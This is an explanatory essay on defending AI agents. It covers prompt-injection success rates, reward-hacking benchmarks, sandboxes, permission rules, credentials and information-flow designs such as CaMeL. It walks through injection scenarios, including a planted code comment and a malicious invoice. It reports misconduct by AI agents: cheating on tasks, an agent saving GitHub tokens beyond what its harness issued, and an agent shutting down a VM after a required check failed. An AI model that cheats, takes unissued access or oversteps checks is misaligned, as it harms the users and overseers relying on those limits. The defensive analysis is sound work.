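| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |

Rounding could explain the result for Opus 4.7, because a true single-attempt rate of 0.06% would give 5.8% after 100 attempts. It can't explain the much larger gaps in the last two rows. Those gaps are more likely to arise because some targets are easier to break than others, so the successes cluster. Suppose each attempt has a 1.25% chance of success against 8% of targets and no chance against the rest. The average success rate is still 0.1%, but 100 attempts per target will break only 5.7% of the targets, because most of the extra attempts go to targets that can't be broken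 or already have been.

Clustering lets a developer look for the weak scenarios and fix them, but an attacker who finds one first will succeed much more often than average.

When *p* is very small, the formula gives roughly *n* times *p*, so an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to have the same chance of success against a model that is ten times as robust. That's a real gain, but attempts can take very little effort. Anthropic notes that one malicious instruction on a public web page can reach every agent that reads the page, without the attacker choosing a victim. The 2.0% that Alderson objected to looks less reassuring in that setting. A block on outgoing connections, by contrast, stops the thousandth request to a forbidden address for the same reason it stops the first, unless the block has a flaw.

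In Anthropic's browsing test, attackers made 10 attempts in each of 129 scenarios, and none of the 1,290 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts this result with OpenAI's admission the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. By the same calculation as before, a true success rate of 0.2% would still give about an 8% chance of no successes in that many independent attempts. The result is excellent, but it can't show whether prompt injection is solved or just rarely succeeds. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, takes a similar view in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), arguing that preventing injection in general is impossible but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

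### Cheating without an attacker

Training also has to stop models from misbehaving when nobody is attacking them. One example is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without really doing it. Gray Swan's tracker measured this in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time. The rate was 50.9% for Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's AI company, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

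Gray Swan explains in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that training often causes models to cheat, because a model rewarded for passing a check can learn to pass it without doing the work. The company thinks developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to 0%, since agents have many chances to cheat each day. An agent that had 100 independent chances to cheat and took each with a probability of 0.8% would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once. With a probability of 4.1%, that chance would be over 98%.

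Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* lists results from CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate listed, at 11%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Gemini and DeepSeek models were at 75% and Grok at 78%. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the higher figure for Opus 5.5 doesn't mean that it got worse. But on both benchmarks, models sold at the same time by different developers have very different rates, which would be strange if models automatically became more honest as they improved.

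### What the gains depend on

As with the imaginary company's sandbox, trained safeguards add less protection when the model is better, but they still help. In Anthropic's tests, probes cut successful attacks on Opus 5's coding by about two-thirds, and auto mode stopped the 3.7% of browser attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Auto mode helped Opus 4.8 far more, bringing the rate down from 31.5%. Probes made little difference when Opus 5 used a computer without reasoning first: 0.39% of attacks succeeded with the model alone and 0.43% with probes, a difference of one attack in 2,800.

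Written safety instructions haven't become redundant either, even though developers are deleting old prompts about reasoning. Anthropic simulated long conversations with users at risk of suicide or self-harm. Opus 5 responded appropriately in 69% of these conversations without the standard instructions from Anthropic's chat service and in 90% with the instructions. Fable 5.1 did so in 60% without the instructions and 94% with them.

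The classifiers on Opus 5 have a side effect that is the closest thing to a better model displacing a trained safeguard. When they detect a risky request, they can pass it to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that this combination behaved slightly worse on some measures than Opus 5 alone, because Opus 5 was better aligned. It kept the arrangement because Opus 4.8 is less capable, so it can do less harm.

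Trained safeguards have improved on the whole because developers have invested in them. Determined experts still defeat them, but the best safeguards now take much more work to beat. AISI, which has seen several developers' defences up close, attributes their strength mostly to the effort and resources companies invest. Companies don't publish what they spend on each safeguard, so outsiders can't calculate how much protection a given amount of effort provides.

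This record fits Sutton's essay better than the claim that trained safeguards are doomed. A model's refusals are lost when the developer retires it, but the developer can train the next model with the same methods and more examples and computation. Developers still need to test the result each time. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8, without added safeguards, resisted prompt injection less well than Opus 4.7, so customers who upgraded could not assume they were still as well protected.

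Even a safeguard that works may protect the public only temporarily. AISI points out that the cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so other developers can soon offer the same ability with weaker safeguards or none. Strong defences on the leading models delay this. Governments and companies can use the delay, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare, for example by strengthening the systems an attacker would target.

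## Sandboxes

A sandbox takes effect once a command is running, whether or not training or a classifier should have stopped it. The sandbox relies mainly on the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls the disk, the network connection and every running program.

### One file write

Suppose an agent fixing the tests in auth.ts reads a comment that an attacker planted. The agent then requests a command that runs the tests but also adds a line to the developer's shell startup file. Commands in that file run whenever the developer opens a terminal, so if the write succeeds, the attacker's line will later run with all of the developer's access.

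The harness starts the command as a process, or running program, and attaches the sandbox's restrictions to it. The process can do any calculation in its own memory, but it can't reach the disk directly. To change a file, it has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The processor pauses the program and runs the kernel's code, which decides whether to carry out the request.

Ordinarily, the kernel only checks whether the user running the program may write to the file. The command runs under the developer's login, and developers may edit their own startup files, so the write would succeed. A sandbox adds another check. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes how OpenAI added one for its coding agent, Codex. Windows keeps a list of which identities may use each file. Wiesen's team created an artificial identity called "sandbox-write"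 and gave it write access to the project folder. Codex then started each command with a token that makes Windows check every write twice. The user must have permission, and so must at least one identity on a short list that includes sandbox-write. The developer may change the startup file but sandbox-write may not, so Windows refuses the write.

Other operating systems get the same result in different ways. On macOS, the built-in Seatbelt feature checks the request against rules the harness supplied when it started the command. On Linux, Codex and Claude Code both use the tool bubblewrap. According to Mintlify's unofficial copy of the Codex documentation, bubblewrap makes the whole file system read-only for the command, then reattaches chosen folders as writable. The command can therefore read the startup file but can't change it.

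When the kernel blocks an operation, it returns an error, the command reports that it lacks permission, and the harness passes that message to the model. The model can try a different command or write a script that starts another program, but every new process inherits the same restrictions. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends enforcing limits in the operating system for this reason. A harness can inspect a command before it starts, but it can't see or control the programs that the command starts.

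The kernel acts as what Anderson's 1972 report calls a reference monitor. Programs can't bypass it because only the kernel can reach the disk. Claude Code's sandbox also blocks writes to Claude Code's settings files, so a command can't loosen its own restrictions. But modern kernels are far too large to test as completely as Anderson required.

### Rules on a process

Seatbelt and bubblewrap are the lightest form of isolation. Commands run on the developer's normal system, with the usual files and tools, and the kernel restricts what they can do. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes the effect on speed as minimal, though some file operations may be slightly slower. Mac users don't need to install anything. A few tools don't work inside the sandbox, including Docker, a program for running containers. The developer can exempt these tools, but then they run without the sandbox's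 protection.

By default, Claude Code and Codex let commands read most of the computer, including files that hold passwords and keys. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that compilers and build tools depend on files all over the machine, so limiting reads to the project folder would break a lot of ordinary work. This broad read access makes the network rules more important. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox has to restrict both files and connections, because an agent with open network access could send out any secret it can read.

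Users of such a sandbox have to trust the entire kernel, which the agent's commands share with every other program on the computer. A command that exploits a serious flaw in the kernel can take over the whole machine.

The user also has to trust the harness, because it decides which commands run in the sandbox. When a command fails because of the sandbox's restrictions, Claude may ask to rerun it without them. The user normally has to approve this, but Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive planted instruction or a tired user's click could let a command run outside the sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. Administrators can turn off both exceptions.

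A sandbox may also cover less than its users expect. In Claude Code, it covers shell commands and the programs they start. The built-in editing tool follows permission rules instead, and MCP servers, small programs that connect an agent to tools or data, run outside the sandbox. Developers who want one boundary around everything can run all of Claude Code inside a sandbox.

### Containers

A container gives a program its own set of files and its own view of processes and the network. The program can't see the computer's other files unless someone mounts them, which means making an outside folder available inside the container. This solves the problem of broad read access, but NVIDIA points out that an ordinary Docker container still shares the computer's kernel. A kernel flaw can therefore expose the whole machine, as it can with Seatbelt or bubblewrap.

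Engineers can reduce that risk by limiting the container's contact with the kernel. The Linux feature seccomp blocks selected system calls, so a program can't exploit a kernel flaw that is reachable only through a blocked call. Seccomp also works without a container, and Codex combines it with bubblewrap.

gVisor goes further by intercepting system calls. It is a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program, handles most of the container's requests itself and makes a much smaller range of requests to the real kernel. An attacker would usually have to break gVisor and then find a way through the few calls it can still make. The user has to trust gVisor's code, but relies less on the huge kernel behind it. The extra step slows down programs that make many system calls, and some programs need calls that gVisor doesn't support. NVIDIA prefers gVisor to a fully shared kernel but warns that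 its guarantees may be weaker than those of a virtual machine.

Containers are also less convenient than rules on a process, because someone has to install the right tools in the container and keep them up to date. The agent can still use anything mounted in the container.

### Virtual machines

A virtual machine (VM) runs a complete operating system with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor gives the VM a share of the memory and processors of the physical computer, called the host, and isolates it from the rest of the system. When an agent's command writes a file, the VM's kernel handles the request. An attacker who took over that kernel would control the VM, but would still need a flaw in the hypervisor, or in the channels connecting it to the VM, to reach the host.

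VMs used to be slow to start, but small ones with fewer features, called "microVMs", now start in hundreds of milliseconds, according to Fedora Magazine's *Sandbox AI coding agents with microVMs on Fedora Linux*. The VMs that the hosting company Fly.io sells for coding agents come online in one to twelve seconds, according to Techzine's *Fly.io puts AI agents in VMs, not containers*. NVIDIA says the overhead of running a VM is often modest compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model.

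Inconvenience is probably the bigger cost. Fedora Magazine warns that the default memory allowance in its setup is too small, so the system may kill the agent's programs, and that an old version of the software stopped the Enter key from working in coding agents. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* compares the options for Claude Code by how much they isolate and how hard they are to set up:

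| Option | What it isolates | Setup effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for commands | Shell commands and the programs they start | Minimal on a Mac, low on Linux |
| Sandbox around Claude Code | The whole Claude Code process, including its file tools | Low |
| Ready-made container | The development environment | Medium |
| Custom container | The development environment | Medium to high |
| Virtual machine | A full operating system | High |
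| Anthropic's cloud | A full operating system on Anthropic's servers | None |

The last row shows that the effort doesn't have to fall on the user. But someone still has to maintain the VM, and the developer's work has to move off their own computer.

### Anthropic's three designs

In May 2026, Anthropic's engineers described three of the company's products, each of which used a different kind of isolation. The chat service claude.ai ran code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasted only for the session. No code ran on the user's computer, so the main task was to protect Anthropic's own systems and isolate customers from one another. The agent could do very little damage, but it couldn't keep a workspace between sessions or use the files on the user's computer.

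Claude Code has to work on the developer's machine to be useful, so Anthropic gave it a process sandbox using Seatbelt or bubblewrap. The user can still approve exceptions, which Anthropic considered reasonable because most users are developers who can read a command and judge what it will do.

Claude Cowork is an agent for general office work. Its users often can't read commands, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their judgement. The first version ran entirely inside a VM on the user's computer. The user chose a folder to share, and the only other part of the computer visible from inside the VM was Claude's settings folder. Login credentials stayed outside the VM. Two of the VM's six main isolation mechanisms operated outside its kernel, so they would still have worked if the agent had gained full control inside the VM.

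In that version of Cowork, the agent loop, which queries the model and runs its tools, also ran inside the VM. Claude Code has a process outside the sandbox that can allow a command to run unsandboxed. Cowork had no such process, so neither a planted instruction nor a careless click could get a command out of the VM.

Running the agent loop inside the VM was secure, but if the VM failed to start, Cowork stopped working and Claude couldn't help the user find the problem. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host and left code execution in the VM. Now, if the VM fails, commands return an error until it recovers, but the user can still talk to Claude and use its file and web tools.

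Anthropic says the move had little effect on security because the VM still controls which files and connections are available to any code the agent runs. That is fair for code, but the agent's own file tools now also run on the host, where an application's permission checks keep them within the shared folders. Those checks may work well, but users didn't have to trust them when everything ran inside the VM. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the VM, where they had been harder to audit and tended to break after updates. It now treats them like any other software a user chooses to install.

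Other developers have separated the loop from the code in the same way. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents keeps the harness outside the environment where generated code runs. If a container is lost, the toolkit can restore the agent's saved state in a new one and continue from the last checkpoint, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026). Willison released three prototypes in *External sandboxes for coding agents* (2026) that run each command from an agent such as Claude Code or Codex in a Linux sandbox, while the agent itself stays outside. The sandbox can access only the folders and websites the user allows.

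Cowork has since moved new sessions to the cloud by default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*. The loop and the code run together in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers, and the agent reaches local files through an app on the user's computer that checks each request. This puts the loop back behind a boundary, but any local file the agent opens now goes to Anthropic's servers for processing.

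Anthropic generally advises matching the strength of the isolation to the user's ability to supervise the agent. That ability may shrink as models improve. Anthropic's engineers observe that agents are writing more ambitious commands, which makes it harder for even a technical user to notice when one goes wrong. Developers may therefore eventually need the kind of boundary that Anthropic built for people who can't read commands.

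### Codex

On a developer's own computer, Codex relies on process rules. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists three modes. In read-only mode, Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In workspace-write mode, the usual choice for local work, it can also edit the project and run routine commands there, but a few folders inside the project stay read-only, including those that hold Codex's settings and the project's Git version history. Full access removes the limits.

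OpenAI chose not to put local Codex in a VM or container because many developers have customised their laptops. Rebuilding that setup elsewhere takes work, and some tools have to run on the laptop itself. However, OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises customers who build their own agents to run workloads in isolated computing environments such as VMs. The cloud version of Codex also runs in isolated containers on OpenAI's servers.

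Windows was the hardest system to support. When Wiesen joined the project in September 2025, Codex had no Windows sandbox, so users had to approve nearly every command or give Codex full access. Microsoft offers a disposable VM, but it would have separated Codex from the developer's project and tools, and the Home edition of Windows doesn't include it. Wiesen's first version needed no administrator rights, but a hostile program could easily get around its network restrictions. The current version adds two user accounts for running commands, so that the Windows firewall can block their network access. It needs administrator approval during setup and separate programs for setting up the sandbox and launching commands. Wiesen concedes that the result isn't particularly simple, and each added part is more code that has to work correctly.

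OpenAI doesn't let its own staff opt out. The Codex settings that OpenAI published for internal use allow only the read-only and workspace-write modes.

### Damage inside the sandbox

Even a flawless sandbox lets an agent damage whatever the owner has put inside it. Techzine mentions a user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, whose agent accidentally deleted the contents of an entire drive. A sandbox limited to one project would have protected everything on the drive except that project, which could be the most valuable thing there.

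A sandboxed agent can also change files in ways that later cause damage outside the sandbox. OpenAI describes an agent that adds malicious code to a tool installed in the project folder. The sandbox permits the change because the folder is writable. If the developer's editor then runs that tool, the malicious code runs outside the sandbox. OpenAI relies on training to make this less likely, since the sandbox can't prevent it without also preventing the agent from doing its job.

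Owners can reduce the damage by granting less access. Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, as writable, or as writable without permission to delete. The last option stops an agent from deleting files, though it could still overwrite their contents. Backups help too. OpenAI advises developers to save their work in Git often so that they can undo an agent's changes, and Fly.io's VMs can return to an earlier saved state.

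Fly.io's sandbox VMs keep their storage between sessions so that the agent doesn't have to rebuild its environment each time. But NVIDIA warns that long-lived sandboxes collect old credentials, code and files from earlier projects, all of which an attacker could use. It recommends deleting the sandbox after each task or rebuilding it on a schedule, such as once a week for a VM.

### What isolation hides

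Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on their employees' computers to record what programs do and flag suspicious behaviour. When businesses evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked Anthropic why this software couldn't monitor activity inside the VM. The VM isolates the agent from the host, but it also appears on the host as a single process, so the EDR software can't record which files the agent opens or which programs it starts.

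Stronger isolation can mean less visibility. Commands in a Seatbelt or bubblewrap sandbox are still processes on the host, where security software can generally observe them. A cloud session runs on someone else's computers, so a company's EDR software can't observe it.

Logs make up for part of the loss. Anthropic says Cowork can export a record of events only after an administrator sets up a destination, and its engineers accept that reading logs afterwards is not the same as live monitoring. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* still warned that Cowork activity didn't appear in audit logs or in the Compliance API, a service that companies use to retrieve records. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes the later addition of a transcript of each session, with its prompts, responses and tool activity. Codex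 can also export logs of its approvals and tool results, but this is off by default.

These records include details EDR software would miss, such as the prompt that led to a command. But a transcript that shows an agent running a test program won't necessarily show every file the program opened. A company that needs that level of detail has to install monitoring inside the sandbox, where a compromised agent might interfere with it, or accept weaker isolation.

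### The rule and the code that enforces it

A sandbox's rules are the part of its protection that doesn't depend on the model. If a process may write only to the project folder, that limit is the same however capable the model is.

A sandbox can perfectly enforce a bad rule. If the rule leaves a password file readable, a weak agent may never find the file, while a stronger agent may find it and work out what the password opens. Writing the rule carefully therefore matters more as models improve, even though the models can't change it.

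Enforcement does depend on the model, because a more capable agent may find and exploit a flaw that earlier ones missed. The risk depends partly on the size of the trusted computing base, which is the code that enforcement relies on. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has released Strands Box, which surrounds an agent with Seatbelt and checks its actions against more detailed rules. A rule might let the agent upload code only after the tests have passed. In Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), Marc Brooker of AWS acknowledges that "more code means more opportunity for bugs", and a bug could let an agent bypass the rules. AWS has tried to limit this risk by testing the code heavily and writing it in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors.

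Skilled attackers have already spent years trying to break older components. Anthropic reports that gVisor, seccomp and hypervisors held up across its products, while software its own engineers built around them failed. This is a good reason to use standard components where possible. But it is one company's experience up to May 2026, and surviving past attackers is weaker evidence that a component will withstand agents that are better at finding flaws.

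## Permissions and credentials

A sandbox limits what an agent's commands can do to a computer. But agents also act through services that run elsewhere, such as email accounts, banks and cloud servers, and the kernel can't control which emails an agent sends or which refunds it issues. Permission rules and credentials set those limits. Credentials are the passwords and tokens that a service accepts as proof of authority.

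### Least privilege and complete mediation

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for designing access limits. One is least privilege, which it applies to users as well as programs. Another is complete mediation, which means checking every access to every object. *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, an online commentary, calls complete mediation "the core of access control today".

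Least privilege limits the damage from mistakes as well as attacks. An agent with read-only access to a sales database may write a bad report, but it can't delete the records. Anthropic notes that companies can deploy a read-only agent far more widely than one that can change live data.

Complete mediation, which is close to Anderson's requirement that no program can skip the check, is hard to achieve when an agent has several ways of doing the same thing. Microsoft's engineers ran into this problem with Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. They had blocked an action in one tool, but the agent could still perform it through a different channel until they closed the gap.

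### The confused deputy

A program can pass every check and still do harm if someone tricks it into using its access on their behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler, a program that translates code, could write in its own folder because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users name a file for debugging output. One user gave it the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

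Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its owner and its user, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Programming it to reject certain file names wouldn't have worked, because some users had good reasons to write in that folder and the set of sensitive files kept changing. The engineers let the compiler switch between its two authorities, but they soon had applications that needed more than two.

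Hardy preferred a solution based on capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a particular object. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of the file's name. A user without a ticket for the billing file could not direct the compiler to overwrite it.

The insider who got an agent to clean up the firewall logs was exploiting a confused deputy. An AI agent is even easier to confuse than a compiler because it may take instructions from anything it reads, so David C doubts that anyone can fully fix the problem in language models.

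The risk grows when a whole team shares one agent. A junior user could teach the agent something that it remembers and later applies in an administrator's session. Microsoft therefore sets up the agent's environment according to the caller's role before the model starts work. The role determines which tools the agent has, which memories it can read or change and which credentials it can use. The agent can never exceed the caller's authority, and the environment can restrict the agent further.

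### How a permission rule applies to a tool call

Claude Code checks tool calls against allow, ask and deny rules. According to *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of slides from a course at the University of Texas at Austin, a matching deny rule always overrides the others. If no rule matches, a default mode applies.

Suppose a developer lets the agent read files, blocks it from the folder that holds login keys, and requires it to ask before uploading code. The default mode accepts edits to files.

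| Requested action | Matching rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read a source file | Allow | Runs |
| Read a login key | Allow and deny | Blocked |
| Upload code | Ask | Waits for the user |
| Edit a source file | None | Runs, because of the default mode |

Claude Code can take permission rules from a user's own settings, a project's shared settings or an employer. It combines them, so a developer can't use a personal allow rule to cancel an employer's deny rule.

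These rules work only when they match what the agent does. A rule that blocks a particular deletion command may not stop a script that deletes the same files. The slides describe such rules as guardrails against accidents, and the sandbox as the control that restricts running programs.

The instructor's own settings, which the slides reproduce, allow every shell command except about 20 disastrous ones. The instructor saves work elsewhere and reviews the agent's changes, but warns students not to start this way. This approach reverses another of the 1975 principles, fail-safe defaults, which *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, a set of slides by the computer scientist David Wagner, summarises as basing access on permission instead of exclusion. An omission from an allowlist stops the agent from doing part of its job, whereas an omission from a list of forbidden commands can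 let it do damage.

### Short-lived, narrow credentials

Permission rules control which requests the harness carries out, while credentials control what the service accepts. The easiest way to connect an agent to a service is to give the agent the user's login, but then the service can't distinguish the agent from the user. The agent, and anyone who steals the login, can therefore do everything the user can.

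A narrowly scoped token is a credential that works only for certain operations or data, and often only for a short time. Claude Cowork, for example, gives its VM a token with reduced access for a single session. Revoking that token doesn't affect the user's own login.

A short credential lifetime doesn't help much if the agent can get a replacement. In an early test of Azure SRE Agent, the agent's token for the code-hosting site GitHub expired. The agent prompted a researcher to complete a new login, then saved the resulting tokens for later use. It did this while trying to finish its task, not because of an attack, and gained access that the harness had never issued.

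Microsoft responded by keeping real credentials out of the agent's VM. A program in the VM that asks for a credential now receives a placeholder, which is useless anywhere else. When the program sends a request, a proxy outside the VM checks the placeholder and replaces it with a short-lived credential. Each placeholder works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. A placeholder for uploading code to one GitHub repository won't work for another, whereas an allowlist of websites can't distinguish between repositories on the same site. The arrangement is much like Hardy's ticket, because the same object identifies the destination and authorises the action.

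Secrets can also reach an agent in the data it reads. Azure SRE Agent once found a customer's credential in a code repository, repeated it in its report, and stored it in memory with a reminder not to use it. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from tool results before the model receives them. The filter can remove only the secrets it recognises, so this protection is less certain than the placeholder.

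### An email assistant

Suppose the owner of a small firm has an AI assistant that can read her inbox and send email. She asks it to summarise this week's invoices and send the summary to her accountant. An attacker has planted text in one of the invoices telling the assistant to forward him the firm's bank statements.

If the assistant is allowed to send email to any address, the only protection is that the model or a classifier might recognise the planted text as an attack. If neither does, the assistant sends the statements, and the mail server accepts the message because the login is valid.

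If the sending tool accepts only addresses in the owner's contact list, and the assistant can't edit that list, the tool will reject the attacker's address even if an invoice fools the model. This holds no matter how persuasive the invoices are or how many the attacker sends. The assistant can still send the summary to the accountant.

The restriction doesn't help if the attacker is a supplier already in the contact list, or if the planted text causes the assistant to give the accountant false figures. It also blocks legitimate work. When the owner types in a new client's address the next day, the tool rejects that too, because it has no record of whether an address came from the owner or from a stranger's invoice.

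### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control keeps that record by attaching labels to data, and uses the labels to decide which actions to allow. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which an integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it.

New data inherits the restrictions of everything that went into it. A summary based on the owner's request and a stranger's email is untrusted because the email is. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, then only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. Before each tool call, ordinary software compares the labels with a policy for that tool. The email assistant could then write to the address its owner typed but not to the one in the invoice.

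In a simple version of this design, the agent soon becomes unable to act, because once the model has read one untrusted email, everything it produces is treated as untrusted, including its decision about what to do next. In 2023, Willison proposed using two models. A privileged model plans the work and requests tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

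CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, combines this arrangement with labels. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example in which an agent has to message Bob about a meeting, and Bob's email address is somewhere in a group chat. CaMeL would handle it like this:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program that fetches the chat, extracts Bob's address and sends the message. It hasn't read the chat.
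2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the chat and stores it where the privileged model can't read it.
3. The interpreter passes the chat to the quarantined model, which returns an email address.
4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with the people who may read it.
5. Before sending the message, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of code that examines the tool, its inputs and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

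Text that an attacker plants in the chat can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never reads that text. It can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, but the address has an untrusted label, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient will block the message. The same policy will also block the message when the address really is Bob's.

CaMeL uses trained models to plan and to read, but its protection doesn't depend on either of them spotting an attack.

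### What CaMeL costs

AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for these designs, consists of 97 tasks involving simulated email, banking, messaging and travel tools, along with planted attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) cites CaMeL's published result with OpenAI's GPT-4o, in which CaMeL completed 53.6% of the tasks and no attack succeeded. In the paper's own test of GPT-4o without any defence, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks, but 57.7% of attacks succeeded. On the median task, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

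Other researchers have measured lower completion rates. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two models. CaMeL completed 67% and 71% of them with its policies off, but only 37.5% with them on, so the policies account for much of the loss.

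Planning in advance also causes failures, because CaMeL can only follow paths that the privileged model included in the plan, whereas an ordinary agent can read a result and add a step if it needs one. This makes CaMeL expensive for agents that operate a computer through its screen, since the plan has to cover whatever might appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a test on 17 such tasks cost $5.40 in model fees, mostly for planning, and adding a consistency check raised this to $11.57.

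### CaMeL's successors

Garby and colleagues found cases in which CaMeL's tracking loses a label, so they created a small programming language and used a proof checker to verify its information-flow rules. Their agent, Randori, runs on this language, which always enforces the rules. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL did with its policies on. Across three models, only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

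Randori completes more tasks partly because its planning model can make exceptions, declaring in advance that it will trust a certain piece of data. Both successful attacks exploited such an exception. The user had asked the agent to make a payment according to the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without exceptions, Randori blocked this attack but completed fewer tasks. The full guarantee applies only to plans that contain no exceptions, since each exception relies on a model's judgement about what to trust.

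*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL to teams of agents. It shows that protecting each agent separately isn't enough, because one agent may include untrusted text in its instructions to another. The paper's system, Multi-CaMeL, keeps instructions and data apart when agents communicate. On a version of AgentDojo for teams, attacks on five models succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately and 0% with Multi-CaMeL.

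Microsoft's researchers have tried to help agents complete more tasks without weakening the rules. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes their earlier system, FIDES, in which the planning model can choose to read untrusted text, but doing so restricts what the agent can do afterwards. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on FIDES. It shows the planning model the labels and policies, so the model can look for a plan that the software will allow. With OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human approval of any action, compared with 50.1% for FIDES.

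### A permitted action at the wrong time

Permissions can't prevent every harmful action, because an action that is harmless in one situation may be disastrous in another. Microsoft had instructed Azure SRE Agent to run five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. Once, the logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent should have stopped, but it matched the situation to a past case in which shutting down had been safe, and went ahead. In Microsoft's summary, the agent had the right authority but took the wrong action.

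The agent had permission to shut down virtual machines, and its request was valid. It hadn't stolen a credential or followed an attacker's instructions. But Microsoft admits that the shutdown went through a path that its approval policy didn't cover. Complete mediation might have prevented this mistake by giving a person the chance to stop it.

A rule about the order of actions can catch some errors of timing. Nikolaou and colleagues designed CaMeLoT to check CaMeL's plans before they run. CaMeLoT turns the plan into a map of every path it could take, then uses a model checker, a program that searches the whole map for violations. One of its rules is for an agent that handles security alerts and can isolate a computer, which means cutting it off from the network:

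**A**[¬isolate **U** confirm]

**A** means "on every path", ¬ means "not" and **U** means "until", so the agent must not isolate a computer until it has confirmed that the computer is the right one. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules and a plan that broke each of them. CaMeLoT caught all seven violations, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught only the one involving untrusted data. This was expected because they had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express. CaMeLoT also rejected the plans that a model wrote from careless requests, including one from a user who was short of time and wanted to skip the approval.

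CaMeLoT could have required the five safety checks to come before the shutdown, but it couldn't have predicted that the logging service would fail. An engineer could have covered that case by building the shutdown tool to refuse any request without five recent, successful results. This hand-written limit wouldn't have depended on the model's judgement, but someone would have had to foresee the problem.

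Microsoft doesn't think engineers can write such rules for everything. Restarting a server may be routine or catastrophic, depending on what the server does and whether the evidence of a fault is sound. For now, the agent can read freely, needs approval to make changes and can't delete anything. Microsoft is building a separate guard that will estimate the risk of each action from the operation, its target and the evidence, and let low-risk actions proceed. It compares this approach to Claude Code's auto mode, which relies on a trained classifier. Microsoft built its system around external limits, but it is turning to something like a trained safeguard for decisions that those limits can't handle.

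### Better models inside the limits

Microsoft expects mistakes like the shutdown to become rarer as models improve, though it gives no figures. Kolluri and colleagues accept that information-flow rules can't guarantee safety when a model hallucinates or misunderstands its task. Such errors occur within the agent's permissions, so reducing them depends largely on training. But the gain may be smaller than it appears, because Microsoft also expects to let better models do more without approval.

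Some evidence suggests that better models could displace designs like CaMeL. Without CaMeL, attacks on the team version of AgentDojo succeeded 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. These figures alone aren't enough to decide whether CaMeL is worth using, because GPT-5.5 did much worse on the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that their zero may reflect the attacks in their benchmark rather than immunity to stronger ones.

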